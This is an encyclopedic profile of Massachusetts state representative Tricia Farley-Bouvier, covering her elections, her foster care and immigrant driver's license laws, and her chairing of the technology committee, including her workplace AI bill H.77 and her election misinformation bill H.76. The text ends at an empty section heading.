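# Tricia Farley-Bouvier: Pittsfield state representative and Massachusetts technology committee chair

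## Winning and holding the Pittsfield seat

Tricia Farley-Bouvier is a Democratic member of the Massachusetts House of Representatives. She has represented Pittsfield, the largest city in Berkshire County, in the west of the state, since a special election in October 2011. Her district is now the 2nd Berkshire. Since 2023 she has also been House chair of the state legislature's Joint Committee on Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity (or technology committee, for short), which considers bills on data privacy and artificial intelligence. Her current term ends on January 6, 2027, and she won reelection in November 2026.

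### How the General Court works

The Massachusetts legislature, formally called the General Court, has a House of 160 members and a Senate of 40. It sits in numbered two-year sessions, with the 193rd covering 2023 and 2024 and the 194th covering 2025 and 2026. A bill that hasn't become law by the end of its session dies, and the sponsor has to refile it under a new number. Most bills go first to a joint committee, which has members and a chair from each chamber. After a hearing, the committee either reports the bill favorably, which means it recommends passage, often in a rewritten version called a new draft, or sends it "to study," which nearly always ends its chances for that session. A major bill with a favorable report usually goes on to the Ways and Means committee of one chamber, where many stop without a vote. If the House and Senate pass different versions, a conference committee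 of three representatives and three senators merges them, and both chambers must pass the merged text before it reaches the governor. The Speaker, whom the House elects from its own members, picks the House chair and the other representatives on each committee, so a representative's specialty is partly the Speaker's choice. More than 6,000 bills are filed each session, according to Farley-Bouvier's website, and most of them end in committee.

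### Teacher, councilor, city official

Farley-Bouvier is from Pittsfield and went to Pittsfield High School. She has a bachelor's degree in special and elementary education from Salve Regina University (1986) and a master's in education from the University of Connecticut, according to Ballotpedia's profile, *Tricia Farley-Bouvier*. BallotReady's profile, also titled *Tricia Farley-Bouvier*, lists teaching, without dates, and working as executive director of the Literacy Network of South Berkshire from 2004 to 2010. She also served on the Pittsfield City Council from 2004 to 2008.

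In 2010 she went to work for the city, first as public affairs coordinator and then, in 2011, as director of administration under Mayor James Ruberto. She resigned as director on August 1, 2011, the same day she turned in her nomination papers for state representative at City Hall. iBerkshires' *Bouvier, Malumphy Return Papers For State House Bids* (2011) describes her as only recently named to the job. BallotReady still mistakenly lists her as director of administration "to present."

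### The 2011 special election

The seat was open because Christopher Speranzo, a Democrat a few months into his third term, had resigned on July 13, 2011 to become a clerk magistrate, the official who runs a court's office and handles some preliminary matters. Ballotpedia's *Mark Jester* places the job at Central Berkshire District Court, but *Farley-Bouvier Wins Special Election*, a local report from election night by Durwin and Daniels, places it in the Superior Court. The appointment was for life, and Durwin and Daniels wrote that his leaving so soon after an election annoyed some voters. Mark Miller of the Green-Rainbow Party, who had nearly beaten Speranzo the previous November, hoped to benefit from that annoyance.

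Farley-Bouvier won a three-way Democratic primary on September 20 with about 38 percent of the vote. The Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth's *Special State Primary Results* (2011) list 1,430 votes for her, 1,234 for Peter White and 1,082 for Ryan Scago. In the special election on October 18, she faced Miller, the independent Pam Malumphy, and Mark Jester, who had won the Republican nomination with 202 write-in votes.

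Farley-Bouvier was more or less the establishment candidate. The city administration backed her strongly, she ran advertisements with Governor Deval Patrick, and *The Berkshire Eagle* endorsed her two days before the vote (Durwin, 2011, *3rd Berkshire Candidates Wrap Up Endorsements*). Miller, whose family had once owned the *Eagle*, called its coverage of the campaign "unfair and appalling."

Farley-Bouvier won narrowly. The Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth's *Special State Election Results* (2011) lists 1,940 votes for her, 1,748 for Miller, 1,325 for Malumphy and 899 for Jester. Turnout was about 24 percent. Her share of just under 33 percent was enough to win because Massachusetts holds no runoffs for legislative seats. Wards 3 and 4 supplied 190 votes of her 192-vote lead over Miller, and across the other five wards she led him by only 881 to 879. Some accounts give a margin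 of 92, which comes from a radio station's unofficial tally that had Miller 100 votes too high. Miller did not ask for a recount.

### Elections since 2011

Nobody ran against her in 2012 or 2014. In 2016 she had two opponents, one after the other.

The first was Mike Bloomberg, a fellow Democrat who had graduated from Pittsfield High School in 2008 and was a first cousin once removed of the former New York mayor of the same name. WAMC's *Pittsfield Rep Farley-Bouvier Fends Democratic Challenger* described experience as the main difference between the candidates and noted that Bloomberg had spent a number of years away from the city. Farley-Bouvier also attributed her win to experience, saying that Pittsfield wanted an "experienced progressive legislator." She won by 2,692 votes to 2,309, or 54 percent to 46, according to the official count in the Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth's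 *2016 State Representative Democratic Primary* (2016). NEPR's *Primary Election Results* (2016) used the city clerk's election-night figures of 2,687 to 2,305, which still circulate.

In November she beat Christopher Connell, an independent, by 11,827 votes to 5,986, according to the Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth's *2016 State Representative General Election* (2016). He was her first general-election opponent since the special election. The primary was much closer. She won it by 383 votes, with about a quarter as many people voting as in November. According to Ballotpedia, she raised $58,071 for 2016, more than twice what she raised for the 2011 race and more than in any other year for which it has a figure.

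She then had no opponent on the ballot in either the primary or the general election in 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2024. Her vote totals mostly followed turnout, rising from 10,883 in 2022 to 15,896 in 2024, so they are a poor measure of how voters rate her. The Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth's *2024 State Representative General Election* (2024) shows that 4,909 of the 20,946 people who cast ballots in the district left her race blank.

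The 2026 election followed the same pattern. Farley-Bouvier was the only candidate in the September 1 Democratic primary and received 4,734 votes (Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth, *2026 State Representative Democratic Primary*, 2026). The state's list of candidates for the November 3 general election is in district order, and hers appears to be the only name for the 2nd Berkshire (Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth, 2026). *2026 Massachusetts General Election Results*, an election-night newsletter, lists her as the winner but gives no vote totals (Hense, 2026).

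Massachusetts incumbents commonly run unopposed. NewBostonPost's *77.5% of Massachusetts Legislature Seats Uncontested This November* (2026) counted 155 primary winners for the legislature's 200 seats who had no major-party opponent in the general election. Still, Farley-Bouvier apparently had an opponent on the ballot in only two of the nine general elections she has won, counting the special election.

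### Why some profiles date her service from 2023

Until the end of 2022, Farley-Bouvier represented the 3rd Berkshire district, which covered nearly all of Pittsfield. WAMC's *Berkshire Delegation Runs Unchallenged In Tuesday's Primary* (2020) names four House members from the county, with Farley-Bouvier in the 3rd district and Paul Mark in the 2nd. Redistricting after the 2020 census cut the county to three House seats. Mark moved to the state Senate, and the Pittsfield seat became the 2nd Berkshire, with new boundaries that included the whole city. WAMC's *A look at what's at stake for the Berkshire County legislative delegation* (2024) uses the new numbering.

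Farley-Bouvier has served in the House without a break since 2011, but websites that organize politicians by district name obscure this. Ballotpedia lists her as having "assumed office" on January 4, 2023 and gives Mark as her predecessor, although further down the same page it lists her years in the 3rd Berkshire. BallotReady lists her in the House in 2011–2012 and again from 2023, omitting the ten years between.

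Farley-Bouvier's district matches the city of Pittsfield. On her website, she says she can put all her effort into it and deals with one mayor and one city council, while many representatives have to balance several towns.

### Committee seats before 2023

Ballotpedia lists her committees for only one session before she became a House chair, the one that began in 2017. In that session she was vice chair of the Joint Committee on Labor and Workforce Development and sat on the Joint Committee on Children, Families and Persons with Disabilities, on Ways and Means, and on a House committee called Technology and Intergovernmental Affairs. The page lists no committees for the sessions that began in 2013, 2015, 2019 and 2021, or for the rest of the session she joined in October 2011.

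So she had at least one technology assignment six years before the Speaker gave her a technology committee to lead. The list doesn't show how long she kept it or how much work it involved. Her seats on the labor and children's committees fit much better with the bills she was filing at the time.

### Foster care

Farley-Bouvier has returned to foster care more often than to any other subject. *Legislative Priorities*, a page on her website, is the fullest guide to this work. It lists her bills by session and notes what became of many of them. Because it is a politician's account of her own record, it is better evidence of what she filed than of who deserves credit for what passed.

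Her main success in this field is the foster parents' bill of rights, a list of guarantees to people who take in children from the state's Department of Children and Families. She filed it in the 2017–2018 and 2019–2020 sessions, and again in 2021–2022 with Representative Donato. It became law on January 4, 2023. She argued that the state was short of foster families and that treating them better would help recruit and keep them.

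Farley-Bouvier has repeatedly filed other proposals that have not passed. Federal law requires a review of every foster child's case every six months, and in Massachusetts the Department of Children and Families, which has custody of the children, carries out the reviews itself. Since 2017, Farley-Bouvier has been trying to move the reviews out of the department. Her earlier bills would have created an independent Foster Care Review Office, with a 15-person board in the 2023 version that included former foster children and retired reviewers. The 2025 version would instead give the reviews to the existing Office of the Child Advocate.

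A second bill would require the department to screen foster children for eligibility for Supplemental Security Income (a federal benefit), help them apply, and keep the payments for them in a dedicated account. The department can currently take those payments and put them toward the ordinary cost of care. A third bill would classify foster parents as public employees so that they could unionize. Both bills reached Senate Ways and Means in the 2023–2024 session and stopped there, and she refiled them in 2025.

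### Schools, health and wages

Her role in education policy is harder to determine. Her website lists higher funding for K–12 schools among the things on which "we have made progress." The legislature did increase that funding, but the website doesn't show that she wrote the legislation. The school bills on her own list are narrower. One would reimburse districts for driving foster children to the school they attended before they moved, and another would let elected student representatives vote on school committees. A recent tax bill would impose a 5 percent tax on companies with more than $25 million a year in Massachusetts digital advertising revenue and spend part of the proceeds on pre-kindergarten and after-school programs.

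Several laws from 2016 and early 2017 trace back to her bills. Massachusetts Legislature records show that she proposed insurance coverage for prescription eye drops as early as 2013, and a later version of that bill became law largely intact in January 2017. Her bill of rights for sexual assault victims was narrowed to a law on preserving evidence, signed in October 2016, and she kept filing the broader version for years. On opioids, Berkshire Magazine's *Tricia Farley-Bouvier* credits her with work on insurance coverage for detox, limits on first-time prescriptions and more treatment beds. She traces one part of the state's March 2016 substance-use law, the language on safe disposal of prescription drugs, to a bill of hers.

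Farley-Bouvier has repeatedly sponsored a bill to end the lower minimum wage for tipped workers. When she filed it in 2023, that minimum was $6.75 an hour, compared with $15 for other workers, and the bill would have closed the gap over seven years. The previous session's version had stalled in the Senate Ways and Means Committee.

### Driver's licenses regardless of immigration status

The best-known law she sponsored is the Work and Family Mobility Act of 2022. It lets Massachusetts residents who cannot prove lawful presence in the country get a standard driver's license by using other documents to prove their identity. The standard license is separate from a REAL ID, the federally compliant card used for boarding flights, and she presented the bill from early on as consistent with the federal rules.

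The legislature's list of Farley-Bouvier's bills for 2013–2014 includes H.3285, which she filed with Senator Jehlen, on licenses for people ineligible for Social Security cards. She filed a bill under the Work and Family Mobility name in 2019, and in 2021 she and Representative Barber filed another version, H.3456. Her website lists H.3456 as enacted on June 9, 2022, about nine years after the first filing.

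Opponents then forced a referendum, and voters statewide kept the law that November, when it appeared on the ballot as Question 4. iBerkshires' *High Turnout in Berkshires Helps Elect New Slate of Officials* reported that the pro-license side led by more than 6,000 votes across Pittsfield and four neighboring communities late on election night. Farley-Bouvier thanked local supporters for getting the message out and said neighbors had made the case to one another on social media.

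### Technology at the edges

Before 2023, her bills involving technology were mostly about roads. In 2017 and 2019 she proposed requiring self-driving cars in Massachusetts to produce no emissions and taxing them by the mile. In six consecutive sessions starting in 2015, she has also filed a bill for a small voluntary trial of charging drivers by the mile in place of the gas tax. Such a charge requires data on how far people drive, and also on where and when they drive if the price varies by road and time of day, as the trial would allow. Recent versions of the bill would therefore require the state to test ways of protecting that data and drivers' privacy. The bill went to study in both the 2021–2022 and 2023–2024 sessions.

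## Running the technology committee

Speaker Ron Mariano named Farley-Bouvier House chair of the technology committee in February 2023. The committee had first met only in September 2021, a few months after a malware attack shut down the state's car inspection system for nearly three weeks, according to NECN's *Committee Plans 'Proactive' Approach to Protect Mass. From Cybercrime*. The Associated Press identified Senator Barry Finegold and Representative Linda Dean Campbell as the chairs at the time.

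Farley-Bouvier became chair before she had filed any bills on the committee's main subjects. Massachusetts Legislature lists of her bills from 2013 through 2024 include none on AI, data privacy or cybersecurity. Apart from her bills on self-driving cars and mileage charges, the closest were a bill to let appointed state boards meet virtually and a 2023 bill on photographing or electronically surveilling certain people. She filed her own AI and privacy bills in January 2025, after nearly two years as chair.

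In a WAMC interview on February 27, 2023 (*MA Rep. Farley-Bouvier to chair joint committee on internet, cybersecurity*), Farley-Bouvier said she was excited by how much of the committee's work touched the life of every person in the state. She put national security, youth safety and youth mental health under public safety, and identity theft, scams and privacy under consumer protection. She also expected the committee to deal with jobs, because she thought advanced technology would cause the economy's next disruption. She didn't mention AI by name, although ChatGPT had been out for about three months. When WAMC asked which of her own bills she wanted to highlight, she talked about foster children, pay for early educators and human trafficking.

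### How a bill moves through the committee

The committee's remit covers advanced information technology, cybersecurity, telecommunications networks, the internet, broadband and "other such matters as may be referred" (Massachusetts Legislature's *Joint Committee on Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity*). The wording is broad enough to include AI and privacy, though it names neither. The committee is also supposed to monitor how existing laws in its field are working, and it can study a problem even if nobody has filed a bill about it.

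Bills reach the committee by referral. The House sent it H.66, a bill on responding to cyberattacks, on February 16, 2023, and the Senate agreed the same day, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to cyberattack response in Massachusetts* (2023). The Massachusetts Legislature's *Joint Rules* (2025) require the committee to hold a public hearing on every bill it receives, a requirement that dates from 1985, so a chair can't kill a bill by refusing to hear it. The two chairs do, however, agree on hearing dates and decide which bills to hear together.

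The chairs have much more discretion after the hearing. They can ask the members to vote on a bill as filed or on a new draft that combines several bills. Members usually vote by poll instead of meeting to debate. The committee has 11 representatives and 6 senators, and until June 2025 they voted as one body, so the House members could outvote the senators on any bill if they were united.

A chair can also let time run out on a bill. In 2024 the deadline for committee reports was the first Wednesday in February, and Farley-Bouvier filed two orders that session to extend it. The House moved the date for one Senate bill to April 8 and then to May 6, according to the legislative tracking site LegiPlex. Committees often send bills to study in bulk. In February 2022, a year before Farley-Bouvier took over, the committee put 13 Senate bills into a single order and sent it to the Rules committees,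 where it died (Massachusetts Legislature (2022)).

Once a bill goes to Ways and Means, the House chair of the technology committee has no power to get it out. The Speaker also picks the chair of House Ways and Means, and has far more say than Farley-Bouvier over what reaches the House floor. Some bills skip Ways and Means. LegiPlex shows that one House bill from the July 2023 hearing went from the technology committee to House Steering, Policy and Scheduling in February 2024, and the House gave it initial approval three weeks later.

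### The hearings of 2023

Farley-Bouvier's first hearing as chair, on March 28, 2023, was informational, with no bills on the agenda. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, was one of the witnesses (Boston University's *Joint Committee on Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity* (2023)).

The committee then took up 40 bills in one afternoon, on July 13. The agenda in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Hearing Details* (2023) ranges from cable contracts and free broadband in public housing to deepfakes and ransomware. Finegold had used ChatGPT to help draft his bill regulating generative AI models, as its title stated. Representative Sean Garballey and Senator Jason Lewis each had a bill for a commission to study government use of automated decision systems, software that makes or helps make decisions about people. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic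 Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, supported the commission. She told the committee that AI was replacing human decisions and that there were "little to no rules" on testing it for accuracy or bias, Banker & Tradesman reported.

The October 19 hearing covered six bills, all on data privacy or biometric information such as fingerprints and face scans. It lasted almost three hours, compared with about three hours and twenty minutes for the 40 bills in July. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Hearing Details* (2023) lists two companion bills for a broad data privacy law, from Representative Andres Vargas and Senator Cynthia Creem, and a rival version from Representative Daniel Carey. Farley-Bouvier had sponsored none of the 46 bills at the two hearings, so her influence that session would have to come through what the committee did with other people's bills.

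### The cybersecurity and AI bill

On December 22, 2023, Farley-Bouvier and her Senate co-chair, Michael Moore, a Democrat from Millbury, announced the first of the committee's two big bills. The members had approved it unanimously. *An Act relative to cybersecurity and artificial intelligence*, S.2539 (Massachusetts Legislature, 2023), was a new draft of 13 earlier bills, eight from the Senate and five from the House. Two of the 13 were Moore's.

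Most of it was about cybersecurity. The summary in Senator Michael Moore's *Landmark Cybersecurity and AI Bill Approved by Legislative Committee* (2023) includes:

- annual-style online training for all state and local public employees, modeled on the state's ethics training
- a board to write a minimum cybersecurity code
- a duty for operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to the state
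- loans to help state agencies replace old computer systems
- wider data breach protections, covering biometric, genetic, health and location data
- a ban on robots and drones that carry weapons, with exceptions for the Defense Department, its contractors and companies that get a waiver from the attorney general

The AI part was stronger than that summary suggests. The bill would have set up a 21-member Automated Decision Making Control Board with the power to write binding regulations, while Moore's office described a commission that would study automated decision systems and recommend rules to the legislature. The board would have covered private users of these systems as well as government. It could have barred government agencies from using them for some purposes and required agencies to explain a decision to the person it affected. Violations would have carried fines of up to $1,000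 a day. The bill went well beyond the study of government systems that Garballey and Lewis had proposed. Finegold's ChatGPT bill was one of the 13 that went into the draft, but the summary lists no rules specifically for generative AI.

Farley-Bouvier publicly argued for the bill only on cybersecurity grounds. She said that threats put residents at risk every day, and that the bill would help state and local government and small businesses limit attacks and recover from them. She credited Moore with leadership on the issue. Moore, but not Farley-Bouvier, also presented the bill as a model for AI policy.

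S.2539 went to the Senate Ways and Means Committee on December 28, 2023, and never left the committee. The official history ends with "no further action taken" on December 31, 2024.

### The first privacy bill

The chairs announced the Massachusetts Data Privacy Act on May 6, 2024, the last day of the extended deadline, and this time reported it in both chambers. The Senate version, S.2770, was a redraft of Creem's bill (Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act establishing the Massachusetts Data Privacy Act* (2024)). The House version, H.4632, merged five others, including those from Vargas and Carey (Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act establishing the Massachusetts Data Privacy Act* (2024)).

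The bill's central idea was data minimization. It would have let companies collect and use only what was reasonably necessary and proportional to their purpose, whatever their privacy policies said. Many privacy laws instead let a company collect what it likes as long as it tells people and lets them opt out. Senator Michael Moore's *Landmark Massachusetts Data Privacy Act Approved by Legislative Committee* (2024) lists the other main provisions. The bill would have let people see and delete their data and opt out of targeted advertising. It would have barred companies from aiming targeted advertising at anyone under 18, using sensitive data for it, or passing sensitive data to a third party without the person's express consent. It would also have banned the sale of location data and required data brokers to register with the state.

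Both the attorney general and individuals could have sued over violations. The individual right to sue, called a private right of action, is usually among the most contested parts of a privacy bill because it exposes companies to many more lawsuits than enforcement by the attorney general alone.

EPIC's *Massachusetts Data Privacy Act Approved by Legislative Committee* (2024) called the bill potentially the strongest state privacy law in the country. EPIC was not a neutral judge, since it had testified for the bill and written the model bill that the Massachusetts text closely followed. EPIC had based its model on the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress.

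Farley-Bouvier argued that companies were collecting more data than ever and selling it legally, "rarely with the consumer's knowledge." She called this a matter of public safety and security as well as consumer protection, and said children in particular needed protection. She had described the committee's work to WAMC in similar terms fifteen months earlier.

The two versions of the privacy bill, S.2770 and H.4632, stalled in the Senate and House Ways and Means committees and died at the end of the year. Both major bills from her first session as chair therefore cleared her committee but never got a floor vote in either chamber. The legislature's records don't include a reason. Reporting the privacy bill in May, with formal sessions due to end on July 31, probably hurt its chances.

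### Moore, and a second session as chair

Moore seems to have taken the lead on cybersecurity and Farley-Bouvier on privacy. In the December 2023 press release she thanked him for his leadership, and in the May 2024 release he thanked her for hers. These thanks are weak evidence, but her later work is consistent with that division.

Committee posts end with the session, so her return wasn't yet official in January 2025, when EPIC (2025) described her as having "most recently" been House chair. She and Moore were both reappointed, and BillTrack50's *Massachusetts Joint Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity Committee* lists them as chairs for 2025–2026.

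They agreed on the need for a privacy law but filed different bills. Moore refiled the 2024 text as S.45 (Massachusetts Legislature (2025)), while Farley-Bouvier filed a new bill, H.78, based on a model from EPIC and Consumer Reports. At the committee's April 2025 hearing, she said that the burden of protecting privacy had fallen on individuals rather than companies for too long. Moore said that "self-regulation does not work," though he also wanted balance, according to Privacy Daily's *Mass Legislators Urge Privacy Action But Face Many Options at Hearing* (2025). He also refiled the cybersecurity and AI bill as S.49. In November 2026 it was back in Senate Ways and Means, where its predecessor had died (Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to cybersecurity and artificial intelligence*).

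More of the committee's bills were about artificial intelligence by the 2025–2026 session. In 2023, one of the 46 bills at its hearings had "artificial intelligence" in the title. BillTrack50's list for 2025–2026 has 61 bills, including 11 with that phrase or "AI" in the title.

### Separate votes since June 2025

The House and Senate adopted new joint rules on June 26, 2025 that changed the chair's job considerably. House members of a joint committee now vote on House bills and senators on Senate bills, though they still hold hearings together. Once a House bill has had its hearing, Farley-Bouvier can call a vote on it at any time. She has to tell Moore first as a courtesy, but he can't block the vote. A majority of the House members voting is enough to report the bill favorably. Moore has the same power over Senate bills.

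The whole committee still votes on bills from the governor and others outside the legislature, money bills filed in the Senate, and constitutional amendments filed in the House.

Farley-Bouvier had voted for the House's proposed joint rules that February, according to her *Voting Record*. The final version gives her more freedom in handling House bills, but she and her House colleagues lose their say over Senate bills. It also lets the committee's House and Senate members more easily send out competing bills on the same subject, leaving the differences to be resolved later.

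Deadlines are tighter too. According to Senate President Karen Spilka's *Fact Sheet* (2025), a House committee chair has 60 days after a hearing to report a House bill and can add 30 more at her discretion. If the committee doesn't act by then, the bill automatically goes to study. In *Beacon Hill's New Rules Are Late But Contain Wins for Democracy* (2025), the advocacy group Progressive Mass welcomed most of the new rules, but it called study orders "a polite way of killing a bill" and warned that committees could use the automatic version to avoid voting.

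Other changes make the committee's work easier for the public to follow. It must give 10 days' notice of a hearing, up from 72 hours, and post each member's vote online within 48 hours.

By autumn the committee's senators and House members were voting separately. In October 2025 the senators voted unanimously for five AI bills, two of which shared titles with Farley-Bouvier's bills. Senator Michael Moore's *Massachusetts Senate Committee Advances Five AI Regulation Bills* (2025) calls the group a "Senate Committee." Moore had no vote when the House members considered a new draft of the privacy bill on November 12. Farley-Bouvier and eight other Democrats voted for it, and the remaining two members, apparently the Republicans, reserved their right to take a position later (Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act establishing the Massachusetts consumer data privacy act* (2025)).

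## Writing rules for artificial intelligence

Farley-Bouvier filed two AI bills in January 2025. H.76, a short bill against false election messages, had no cosponsors, but the House passed a rewritten version in February 2026. H.77, a much longer bill on how employers and state agencies use AI, had 26 cosponsors, including two senators. It would change far more than H.76, and it stalled in House Ways and Means.

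### The software H.77 covers

H.77, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act fostering artificial intelligence responsibility* (2025), would add a chapter on workplace technology to the state's labor laws. Supporters call it the FAIR Act, after the initials of its title. Senator Dylan Fernandes filed the Senate companion bill, S.35.

H.77 defines an automated decision system as software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, ranking, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces a human decision about people. This definition could include a simple statistical formula that few people would call AI. It excludes spam filters, calculators and spreadsheets as long as they don't feed into employment decisions or materially affect people.

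An electronic monitoring tool is anything that collects data on workers' activities or communications, other than a person watching them directly. Cameras, keystroke loggers and handheld scanners would count. The rules would apply to state and local government as well as private employers, with no exemption for small businesses.

The bill's main sections mostly refer to an "automated employment decision tool," a term the bill never defines, and one cross-reference is to a "section one thousand twelve" that doesn't exist. The drafters seem to have borrowed text from another bill without fully adapting it.

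### When an employer could monitor workers

An employer could use electronic monitoring mainly for one of six purposes:

- helping workers do an essential part of their job
- checking the quality of goods and services
- assessing performance periodically, over at least a full day at a time
- complying with employment law and other relevant laws
- protecting workers' health and safety, or the security of buildings and computer networks
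- administering wages and benefits

The state's Department of Labor Standards could add to the list. Even for a permitted purpose, employers would have to choose the least invasive method, monitoring as few workers and collecting as little data as possible. One clause of the bill requires employers to delete the data once it has served its purpose, which conflicts with another clause requiring them to keep records of it for three years.

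Employers would also need written consent from every employee and job candidate they monitor. Before that, they would have to explain in writing what data they collect and when, where they store it, whether decision software uses it, and why no less invasive method would work.

Consent is a weak protection for people who need the job. H.77 would bar retaliation against an employee who refuses a practice they believe in good faith is illegal, but it doesn't clearly protect someone who refuses lawful monitoring. The outright limits on what employers can do would probably matter more.

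The bill would ban some practices even with consent. Employers couldn't use monitoring tools that analyze workers' emotions, voices or gait, and they could use facial recognition only for security. They couldn't put cameras or microphones in bathrooms, locker rooms, break rooms or cafeterias, or film or record employees working at home, including by webcam. They also couldn't monitor workers off duty, use monitoring to find out about their health or union activity, or make them install tracking apps on their own phones.

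### When software could judge workers

Before using decision software on employees or candidates, an employer would need an impact assessment from an independent auditor. The auditor couldn't have worked for the software's developer or user, or had a financial interest in either, within the past five years. The assessment would have to cover whether the software measures job performance in a scientifically valid way, whether it disadvantages people by race, sex, disability or other protected traits, and how it affects privacy and working conditions. The employer would have to get a new assessment every year and send each one, or a summary, to the state for a public registry.

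If the auditor found a discriminatory effect, the employer would have to stop using the software until it had taken reasonable steps to fix the problem and described them in writing to employees, the auditor and the state. The employer wouldn't need the state's approval to start using the software again.

H.77 would also forbid employers from relying primarily on software output or monitoring data when they hire, promote, discipline, fire or set pay. A person would have to review the output, exercise independent judgment and consider other evidence. The employer would have to appoint an internal reviewer with the expertise, time and authority to challenge the software's results.

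One of the bans on decision software could be broader than its drafters intended. It would stop employers from using such software to predict a person's beliefs, personality, emotional state or "other characteristic or behavior." Read literally, that would include predicting whether an applicant will do the job well, which is what a lot of hiring software is for.

### A warehouse worker's productivity score

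Suppose a warehouse gives its workers handheld scanners. Each scan records an item, a worker and a time, and software turns a week of scans into a productivity score. The scanner system is an electronic monitoring tool, and the scoring software is an automated decision system.

Before using the score, the employer would have to get an independent assessment of both the monitoring and the scoring. It would have to tell workers that their scans feed into a score, explain what standard they have to meet, and get their written consent to the monitoring. It would also have to give them at least ten business days' notice of the scoring software, along with the results of the latest assessment and instructions for requesting an alternative.

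Suppose one worker's score falls below the standard and her manager wants to fire her. The manager would have to check that the scans are accurate, deal with any correction she has requested, and look at something besides the data, such as her supervisor's evaluation. A faulty scanner or a week of unusually heavy items might explain the low score. If the employer still decided to fire her, it would have to tell her, at least 30 days before the firing took effect, which tools and data it had used.

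The employer could probably count a low weekly total of scans against her. But if the software also logs every minute in which she isn't scanning, the employer couldn't punish her based on that log except for egregious misconduct, such as endangering coworkers.

### Enforcement and state agencies

Workers could sue over a firing or other adverse action that resulted from a practice the bill bans. They could sue the company, as well as its president, treasurer and responsible managers personally. If the warehouse worker won $10,000 in restitution, she would get another $20,000 in liquidated damages, plus interest and legal fees. A court could add punitive damages. But because this right to sue depends on an adverse action, a worker whose employer monitored her illegally and then did nothing with the data would have to find another legal route.

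H.77 would also protect some employees who refuse to follow an AI system's output. The employee would need a professional license or independent discretion in the job, and would first have to warn the employer that following the output could cause harm. The protection would apply only when the danger is too urgent to wait for the state to step in.

The rest of H.77 covers state agencies. They couldn't use an automated decision system for public benefits, or for anything else that materially affects a person's rights, safety or welfare, unless a law specifically authorized it. They would also need an impact assessment at least every two years and would have to stop using any system that produced discriminatory results. This is stricter than S.2539, the previous session's cybersecurity and AI bill, which would have let a board bar particular uses. Because H.77 has a broad definition and no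 transition period, it might also restrict ordinary statistical tools that agencies already use.

### The September 2025 hearing

The technology committee took up both bills on September 11, 2025, with Farley-Bouvier and Moore presiding. Unions were the main supporters of H.77. Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, a union federation with nearly 500,000 members, said the state could show how to use AI fairly if it consulted workers from the start (State House News Service, *Lawmakers eyeing regulation seem torn over AI risks, rewards*, 2025). Asked whether too much regulation would stifle innovation, she replied that business had made the same complaint about overtime and child safety laws. Lynch, Ballantyne and Scherer argued in an op-ed for the bill, *We need to protect workers from dangerous bossware technology*, that the state had to act because the Trump administration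 wouldn't. "Bossware" is a critical name for software that monitors and manages employees.

Jim Durkin of AFSCME Council 93, a public employees' union, complained about automated résumé screening as well as surveillance. Adam Kaszynski, a union president from the North Shore, read a letter from a dentist who had stopped taking a member's insurance, partly because of AI-driven claim denials. H.77 probably wouldn't help much with claim denials, since it regulates employers and not insurers.

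Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Urge Caution on Massachusetts AI, ‘Bossware’ Bills* (2025) reported that tech industry witnesses urged caution. Brianna January of Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, accepted that some regulation was necessary but warned that too much would deter startups. Her main example was New York's RAISE Act, whose requirements apply to companies that spend more than a certain amount developing their algorithms. She argued that a startup hoping to grow that large would choose another state. She also noted that Colorado officials were reconsidering their own AI law.

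These are reasonable concerns about AI regulation in general, but they have little bearing on H.77, which has no spending threshold and mostly regulates the employers who use AI, not the companies that develop it. The cost of audits, consent forms and legal risk for a small employer seems a more direct objection. The Massachusetts Bankers Association (2025) commented on H.77 and several other AI bills, stressing that banks already use AI under heavy regulation.

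Farley-Bouvier replied to January that companies in the privacy debate had repeatedly told lawmakers "don't do this." She asked the group to help lawmakers find solutions instead, State House News Service reported.

### Where H.77 stands

The committee's senators sent S.35 to Senate Ways and Means on October 16, 2025 (LegiScan, *MA S35*, 2025). The committee's House members sent H.77 to House Ways and Means on December 24, where it remained at the end of August 2026 (LegiScan, *MA H77*, 2025).

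Fernandes tried again in July 2026, offering the text as an amendment to the Senate's version of a large economic development bill, according to a Massachusetts Legislature document. It is unclear what the Senate did with the amendment.

H.77 has little time left. Formal sessions in an election year used to end on July 31. Healy (2026) explained in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* that new rules let the legislature hold them later for bills from conference committees. H.77 is still in Ways and Means, so this exception doesn't help it. Unless the bill becomes law before the session ends in early January 2027, Farley-Bouvier will have to refile it.

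### The election bill

H.76, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to protect against election misinformation* (2025), would apply in the 90 days before any election with a candidate on the ballot. It would ban false messages about five subjects: when and where to vote, how to register, how to vote, the certification of an election, and who has endorsed a candidate or ballot question. The ban would cover any medium, including a printed flyer with the wrong election date, even if no AI was involved. But it would not cover a fake video of a candidate confessing to a crime, because that isn't about any of the five subjects.

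A violation would require the sender to intend to mislead voters and act with "actual malice," which in American law generally means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. A plaintiff would have to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases.

The bill exempts satire, parody, news reports that make clear the material is manipulated or of doubtful authenticity, and broadcasters that run it as paid advertising. It also leaves online platforms' protections under federal law in place.

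H.76 has no fines or jail terms. The attorney general could ask a court to stop the message, and so could a person whose voice or likeness appears in it. That person could also sue for damages. Only the attorney general could act against a plain flyer with the wrong election date, because nobody's voice or likeness appears in it.

*R Street Testimony in Opposition to MA S 44 and H 76* (McIsaac, 2025) opposed the bill on behalf of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets and limited government. The committee's House members approved the bill 8 to 1 in December 2025, with two members taking neither side, according to PRIA, a bill-tracking service.

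### The House votes of February 2026

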